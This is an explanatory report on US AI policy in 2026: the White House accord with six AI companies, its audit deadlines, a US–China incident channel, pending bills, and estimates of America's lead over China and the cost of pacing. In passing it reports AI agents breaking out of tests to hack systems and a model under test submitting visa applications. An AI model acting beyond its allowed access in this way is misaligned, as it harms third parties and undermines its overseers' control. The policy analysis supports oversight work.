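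Amodei was less sure of this than the plan might suggest. He called the speed of AI progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down" in an interview with CBS News (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026). But he said the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down, as Qi noted.

### Answers from Washington and Beijing

House Speaker Mike Johnson replied on 15 September that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Amodei had proposed pacing, not a moratorium, and Johnson didn't explain why a partial slowdown would also lose that edge. Bessent said that AI companies should be accountable for what they create but that it was important to stay ahead of China. Accountability can make a company more careful, because it has to pay for the damage it does.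 It works less well for the disasters Amodei had in mind, which could cost more than any company could pay.

Chinese officials and commentators were suspicious of the whole debate. Guo said at a press conference that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the global governance of AI. The experts whom Qi interviewed for the state newspaper *Global Times* went further:

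- Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. He predicted that no American company would actually do so.
- Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the warnings about runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage.
- Zhou Mi, of a research academy under China's commerce ministry, said that Americans assume other countries "will do to them what they would do to others".

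A state newspaper has its own reasons for printing such views, and the views don't show whether the risks are real. But a Chinese reader could reasonably see Amodei's essay as a plan to keep China behind, because that was part of it. Amodei would say that democracies can't safely slow down unless China is behind. This may be true, but trying to keep China behind also makes it harder to persuade China to join.

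Ma's prediction proved too cynical in at least one case. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model because of safety concerns. Altman said the next day that the company was pacing its progress, which "includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Outsiders had to rely on the company's own account of which models it chose not to train.

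### The incident channel

Xi visited Washington in late September. Fears of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

Such a channel could matter a great deal in a crisis. After the summer's break-ins, it was no longer far-fetched that an American company's AI agents could break out of a test and attack a Chinese power company's computers. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the American government and retaliate. With a channel, American officials could quickly explain what had happened and help stop the agents, if the company had told them.

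The channel is therefore a real precaution against loss of control, a risk that the May protocol on criminals hardly addressed. But it would help only after something had gone wrong, and neither country agreed to train or release models more slowly.

### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump had lunch with technology executives at the White House and signed an accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", with six of them: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, by then part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023, did not sign.

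The accord begins from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. It then sets out four layers of checks, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes:

1. *Internal controls.* The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls cover areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
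2. *An internal team.* A separate group of employees makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. *An external auditor.* An independent outsider assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. *A board committee.* Independent directors receive reports from all of these people and oversee the response.

The first layer addresses loss of control more directly than the June testing order had, because it covers whether a model hacks without being asked. It also covers training, so it could catch accidents that happen long before a model is ready for release.

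The accord's audits are weaker than financial audits. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against accounting standards that the company did not write. The accord contains no such standard for AI safety, so each company designs its own controls and the auditor checks that they work as designed. If a company decided to inspect one in every thousand of its agents' sessions for signs of hacking, the auditor could truthfully report that the inspections took place as planned, even though they would miss most break-ins.

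Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He said the companies "understand that they have to self-police". But according to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

The best argument for the accord is that the companies know their own models better than any official does, and that rules written in a hurry may soon be out of date. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but said it left other questions open.

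Narayanan's colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing", and expected the consequences of hacking incidents to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, wanted legal liability and regulation, arguing that companies race because other people bear much of the harm when things go wrong. An accord that leaves other people bearing that harm does little to change the companies' incentives. Rugaber and colleagues pointed out that some signatories had already taken or promised some of these steps.

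Trump had political reasons to sign an agreement, with the midterm elections five weeks away. In a poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He also had close ties to the industry. Brockman and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee.

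### "Why would I want to do anything?"

Earlier on the day of the accord, Trump said he expected AI to be bigger than the industrial revolution and promised never to stifle it. "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot," he said. He described AI as a contest between the United States and China with no "second place". Asked about working with China, he said he hadn't wanted to do anything "because we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?"

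In May Bessent had thought that the American lead made talks possible, but in September Trump thought it made them unnecessary. Both views can be right, because a country that is ahead usually has more bargaining power and less need to bargain. But together they leave little room for a deal, because Trump sees no reason to make one while America leads and, by Bessent's account, China would lose interest if it took the lead.

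Bessent had also been guessing how China would behave if it were ahead. Trump's remark was a fair example of the behaviour Bessent expected from China. This makes Zhou's complaint that Americans attribute their own habits to others seem rather more credible.

Trump's remarks did not fully reflect his policy. He had just agreed to the incident channel, which suggests that he was willing to cooperate when the United States gave up nothing by doing so. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) noted the same contrast between the progress at the summit and what he said afterwards. The remarks still bear on the argument that a lead allows time for safety work. Slowing down should be easiest when the lead is large, but Trump, who believed it was large, treated its size as a reason to carry on.

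### The task force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to handle AI policy, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Its vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, who had negotiated for the War Department in its dispute with Anthropic. Trump had told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI changed its name again to match.

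An accident prompted the task force's first action. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman who said an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. Although the administration was relying on companies to police themselves, the task force told AI companies in mid-October to report incidents and sternly warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

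The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle rapid AI development. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, it asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: cyberattacks on important infrastructure, the misuse of biology, and "model control and accountability". The third meant the government was at least studying the danger that developers might lose control of their models.

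The accord had contained no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, set out:

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a group of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
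| 31 December 2026 | Make public a dated plan for its technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for these safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is complying |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quoted a Semafor report saying that the meeting added "heft" to the agreement. The meeting did make the promises easier to check, because it set deadlines. In October there was no way to tell whether a company was late in hiring an auditor, but it will be possible to check in January. Biden's 2023 commitments had no such deadlines.

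The commitments remain voluntary, and no deadline requires the auditors to finish their work. Companies may also hire auditors a month before they have standards to audit. A company could meet every deadline without changing when it trains or releases a model.

### The midterms and three bills

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November. They took at least 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Candidates from both parties had campaigned on AI, though mostly on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The firm expected the new Congress to hold hearings and issue subpoenas on chip exports, military AI and how companies test their models before release.

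WilmerHale also advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these matched what they told Congress and regulators. A company that breaks the accord may therefore face difficult questions under oath, even though nobody can enforce the accord.

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by 4 December, none of which had become law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the publication Transformer. All three would set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws. They differ mainly in how far they go beyond that:

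- *The FRONTIER Act*, from Representative Lori Trahan, contains no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
- *The MONITOR Act*, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model.
- *The SAFE AI Act*, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Developers would be liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. The government could also require limits on how quickly capabilities grow.

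The last of these powers would amount to pacing by law, which neither Biden nor Trump had proposed. No company wants to slow down alone, and the limit would solve that problem by applying to its American competitors too, though not to Chinese developers. Most of the act's measures would start 18 months after passage, so a law passed in January 2027 would have little effect before July 2028.

Trump could veto any of these bills. Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 34 more votes in the House and 12 in the Senate. A law that turned the accord's audits into requirements probably has a better chance, because Trump has already agreed in writing that this might make sense one day. Bills that Congress doesn't pass by early January expire, and their sponsors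 would have to reintroduce them.

### The five questions

The government accepted no delay in either the accord or the talks with China. OpenAI held back a model the day before the accord, but that was its own decision. The three bills would let officials stop a release, and one would also let them slow development.

None of these promises legally bound a developer. The task force's warning about unreported incidents came closest to doing so. The 3 December deadlines let the public notice if a company fell behind.

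The accord left companies to pay for the checks on their own models. This may well provide more money than CAISI ever had, but the companies would decide how to spend it. The government's contribution to research was a report from its science advisers.

The administration agreed with China to share best practices and to communicate about accidents. Both are useful, and a later agreement on restraint would probably need something like them first. But neither was an offer of mutual restraint, and Trump said he saw no reason to make one.

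Officials cited the American lead in AI as a reason both to talk to China and to refuse to slow down. Bessent's argument in May is the clearest case in these years of an official using the lead to justify cooperating with China. He never suggested using any of the lead to give American developers more time.

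## How large the lead was and whether caution would have cost it

On 29 September 2026, Trump said the United States was leading in AI "by a lot". Six days later, Jake Sullivan said at Harvard that the lead in frontier models was "probably somewhere in the order of six months or so". Ylli Bajraktari, who had directed the 2021 commission, agreed that the country was ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). These descriptions differ partly because people measure the lead in different ways.

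### Ways to measure a lead

- *Months between comparable models:* how long ago an American model first did as well as the best Chinese model does now.
- *Benchmark scores:* how far apart the two countries' best models are on the same tests.
- *Computing power:* how many AI chips each country has installed, adjusted for their speed.
- *Chip production:* how much new computing power each country's chip companies can make.
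- *Adoption:* how widely people, companies and armed forces use AI.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two ways to measure a lead in months. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which nobody can know in advance. A government deciding whether it can wait needs the forward-looking gap, but most published estimates are of the backward-looking one.

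Measuring the lead in months requires deciding when two models are equally good. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates how hard each test is and how well the test separates strong models from weak ones, then finds the ability level that best fits each model's results. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

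### From years to months

In 2022 some experts thought American AI was at least three years ahead of China's (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). DeepSeek's R1 model, released on 20 January 2025, did the most to change that view and alarmed American investors.

R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o1-mini, released four months earlier, had scored 136.6, and its o1, released five weeks earlier, had scored 142.7. R1 was therefore between one and four months behind OpenAI. Epoch AI also found that the best American models were gaining about 14 points a year, so the gap between R1 and o1 amounted to roughly three months of progress. The margins of error were wide enough that R1 might have been level with either model.

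In July 2025 the Center for a New American Security argued that efficient models like R1 had not made computing power less important, and it expected the gap between the United States and China to widen if current trends held. For the next year that forecast looked wrong. In April 2026 a Stanford University report put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Chow wrote in the *South China Morning Post* that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". The newspaper belongs to Alibaba, which had also just released a new model.

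Estimates of how far behind Kimi K3 was vary with the index used. On the index from the company Artificial Analysis, scaling01 calculated a backward-looking gap of 1.2 to 1.6 months. On Epoch AI's index, the model was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Short coding tasks and tasks for AI agents make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, so scaling01 regarded it as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability. The forward-looking gap was longer, since at their recent pace the fastest-improving Chinese developers would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview almost nine months after its announcement.

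Artificial Analysis then changed its tests in late October, adding harder research and engineering tasks and more questions that it keeps private. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) pointed out that Kimi K3.1 Pro dropped from fourth place to 12th although the model had not changed. It scored 47, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. 祁 thought the new tests were fairer because they showed weaknesses that older ones had missed.

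Private tests make it harder for developers to train for the questions, but outsiders have to trust whoever runs the tests. CAISI compared a DeepSeek model with American ones in May 2026. In the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, a commenter suggested an uncharitable summary of the comparison, which was that the US government had found that American models do best on tests only the US government can run.

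| Date | American lead in models | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | No figure in months; China could take the lead within a decade | The 2021 commission's judgement |
| Late 2022 | Three years or more | Experts' opinions, reported by Chow |
| January 2025 | 6 to 18 months | Estimates cited by a Biden White House official |
| January 2025 | 3 to 6 months | David Sacks's judgement |
| 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average | Epoch AI's index |
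| July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01, from the Artificial Analysis index |
| July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01, from Epoch AI's index |
| October 2026 | About 6 months | Sullivan's judgement |
| November 2026 | 6 to 9 months | Dan Wang's judgement |

Wang's estimate comes from the Hoover Institution's *America and China*. Later that month, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. The United States had tightened its chip controls, and American companies were cracking down on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

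All these figures understate the American lead when American developers hold back their best models, because they compare only models that outsiders can test or at least read about. Anthropic's staff, for example, had been using a version of Mythos Preview since 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model, which it never released to the public.

### Computing power, chips and users

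Measured by computing power, the lead is much larger. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, published in April 2025, used public data on more than 500 large systems and found that the United States had about three-quarters of their total performance and China 15%, a ratio of five to one. The following month, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the shares at 77% and 12%, counting chips for all purposes. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gave a ratio of ten to one, and Wang said about seven to one.

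The American lead is smaller when measured by data centres' power capacity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) estimated in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that American data centres would have a capacity of 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and Chinese ones more than 24. These figures include data centres of every kind, many of which hold few AI chips. They also noted that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

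In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing power of one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They put it at the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to identify the type and size of the cooling equipment, from which they calculated how much heat the buildings could shed and therefore how much power the computers could use. They inferred from Huawei's sales which chips were probably there.

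According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data centre in August 2024 was an American one equal to about 80,000 H100s. China's Horinger site was about that size in November 2026, which put it about 27 months behind. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028. The largest American site had passed that level by February 2025, so the gap would then be about three years. This is only a rough guide to the two countries' positions, because two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger and developers can spread their work over several sites.

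The gap is wider in chip production. Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Sullivan gave a similar figure of 4%, but he said that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad bring China's effective share closer to 40%. If he is right, most of the computing power that Chinese developers use depends on how well the United States enforces its rules.

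Adoption is the hardest to sum up in one number. JPMorganChase describes the American strategy as a bet that the most capable models will bring lasting strategic advantage, and the Chinese one as a bet on wide use of cheap, "good enough" models. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had 345 million monthly users in 2026, according to Everlyn and colleagues. If adoption matters most, a month's wait for a new model does little harm, because people can keep using the old one. Rules that keep hospitals or factories from using AI at all would do much more harm.

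### China's own testing rule

Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, writes that China has regulated AI more heavily than any other country and largely caught up anyway. Sheehan is replying to opponents of AI rules, who often say that such rules would hand the lead to China.

His main evidence is China's 2023 regulation on generative AI. Companies must register a model with the government and test it before they release it publicly. They ask it thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from subverting state power to age discrimination, and it has to answer at least 90% of them "correctly". They must also screen the training data. The rule slowed companies down at first. Some waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. When the rule took effect, Chinese models were far behind American ones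 and seemed likely to fall further back, but within two years they were competitive.

China's experience is good evidence against the claim that any binding test before release will ruin a country's AI industry. Its test was compulsory, and some companies waited longer than the 90 days in the draft order that Trump refused to sign.

China's experience is weaker evidence that such rules don't slow progress. Nobody knows how fast China would have caught up without them, or what the companies that left the field might have built. China was also behind, so its developers could learn from the leader's published research and distil its models while they waited for approval. They could also keep working, because the rule delayed release rather than training. And the rule's main purpose was censorship, so it doesn't show how much a serious test for dangerous abilities would slow developers.

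Sheehan accepts much of this. He says regulation did not cause China's progress, and that money, talent and computing power matter far more than policy. That also weakens the case against American testing rules, because if those factors mostly decide who leads, a modest rule is unlikely to change who does.

### A 30-day and a 90-day wait

Suppose American developers are six months (180 days) ahead and must wait before releasing each major model, either 30 days, as in Trump's June order, or 90 days, as in the earlier draft.

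In the first scenario, the whole delay is lost because researchers stop work and chips sit idle until the wait ends. Developers then lose 30 or 90 days with each release, and the losses add up. With two major models a year, the 30-day wait would use up the lead in three years and the 90-day wait in one.

If development continues while officials test a finished model, the company starts its next model on schedule. Every model reaches the public late by the same amount, so the delays don't add up.

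| Lead remaining, in days | 30-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Work stops: after one model | 150 | 90 |
| Work stops: after two models | 120 | 0 |
| Work continues: lead in released models, after any number | 150 | 90 |
| Work continues: lead in development | 180 | 180 |

The second assumption is much closer to what the order and the draft involved, since neither would have stopped a developer from training its next model. The developer would still lose one to three months of sales while it waited to release each new model, and sales help pay for chips. It would also learn later how the model behaves with ordinary users. But Chinese developers can't distil a model they can't use, so the wait would probably slow them a little too.

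The effect of delaying a release depends on the size of the lead. If the lead were only 45 days, as the Artificial Analysis index suggested in July 2026, a 30-day wait would leave 15 days, and a 90-day wait would let a Chinese developer release a comparable model 45 days before the American one. If the lead were nine months, American developers would still be six months ahead after a 90-day wait. On either estimate, a 30-day wait would still leave American developers ahead, as long as development continued during the wait.

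### Whether the United States can afford to pace

Pacing is a more demanding kind of caution because it slows development itself. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the country could bear the slowdown. He assumes that pacing would be good for safety and examines only its effect on national security. By pacing, he means something like limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research while they continue selling their existing models.

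He mainly argues that America's real advantage is a multiyear lead in computing power, which he puts at nine to one, rather than a few months' lead in research. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. He thinks this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. This is close to a square-root rule, under which four times the computing power doubles the speed. The American company could therefore match its rival's pace with less than a third of its own computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

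Parrack also considers what happens if the two countries' models become equally good. If China has one unit of computing power and the United States has nine, and each uses half a unit for research, China has half a unit left to run its models and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. That assumes American companies together use only as much for research as China does. If four of them each used half a unit, the United States would have seven units left, which is still 14 times as much.

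He adds that racing also causes setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A steadier pace might avoid some of these problems and would allow time to protect models from theft.

The weakest part of the argument is the step from more computing power to faster research. American companies have had far more chips than Chinese ones for years, so if that made their research almost twice as fast, their lead should have grown. On Epoch AI's index, it was smaller in July 2026 than its average since 2023. Parrack expects computing power to matter more as AI does more of the research, which is plausible but still a forecast. Chinese developers have also borrowed heavily from American ones. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the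 wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that what matters for pacing is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets through smuggled chips, distillation and spying. The AI Futures Project makes a related point in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones by giving them weaker models to copy.

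Parrack recognises that his figures also depend on export controls. If the United States sold China three million H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Exporters had asked to sell China more than three million AI chips, and the Commerce Department had approved about a quarter of them. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its computing power in a single project while American companies compete. If the United States had nine units of computing power to China's one and four American companies shared them equally, each company would still lead China, but by 2.25 to one instead of nine to one.

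*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes letting companies use only 15% of their computing power to make models more capable, with independent auditors checking compliance. Larsen and Dean estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion" by about a year, which is twice Sullivan's estimate of the lead. In their example, a company starts out using 64% for such research. If that company had Parrack's 3.5-to-one advantage and its Chinese rival also used 64%, the cut would leave the American company with about 0.82 times its rival's research computing power. By the square-root rule, it would then work about 9% more slowly than its rival and lose roughly one month of its lead each year. The lead would last several years at that rate, but only if the ratio, the rule and the export controls all held.

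### A lead that nobody could win back

In the *Washington Post* column *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) bases the case against slowing down on AI's ability to improve itself. If the Soviet Union pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could build more. But better AI helps build the next generation of AI, so a country that fell behind might fall further behind every month. Thiessen quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence technology company Anduril, who says there is "such a thing as losing a lead that is never recoverable".

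Uncertainty about the lead strengthens this argument. A government that thinks it has a six-month lead might have only six weeks, and might discover the mistake too late to correct it. Someone who believes this can accept every step of Parrack's reasoning and still reject pacing, because the harm from being wrong would be permanent.

The argument about rapid self-improvement is a serious one against a long slowdown by one country. It is weak against a 30-day test, because research would continue during the test, and so would the self-improvement. It also leaves out loss of control, which would be harder to prevent if AI began to improve itself that quickly. Brose himself said the country had to be as careful as humanly possible.

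Sullivan believed the lead was short, but he told a Harvard audience that perhaps the most important race was "avoiding a race to the bottom", in which each side is too intent on winning to take safety measures. He thought guardrails could ultimately speed innovation, but that China was not yet ready for an agreement on pacing. Until it is, any slowdown by the United States would shrink its lead.
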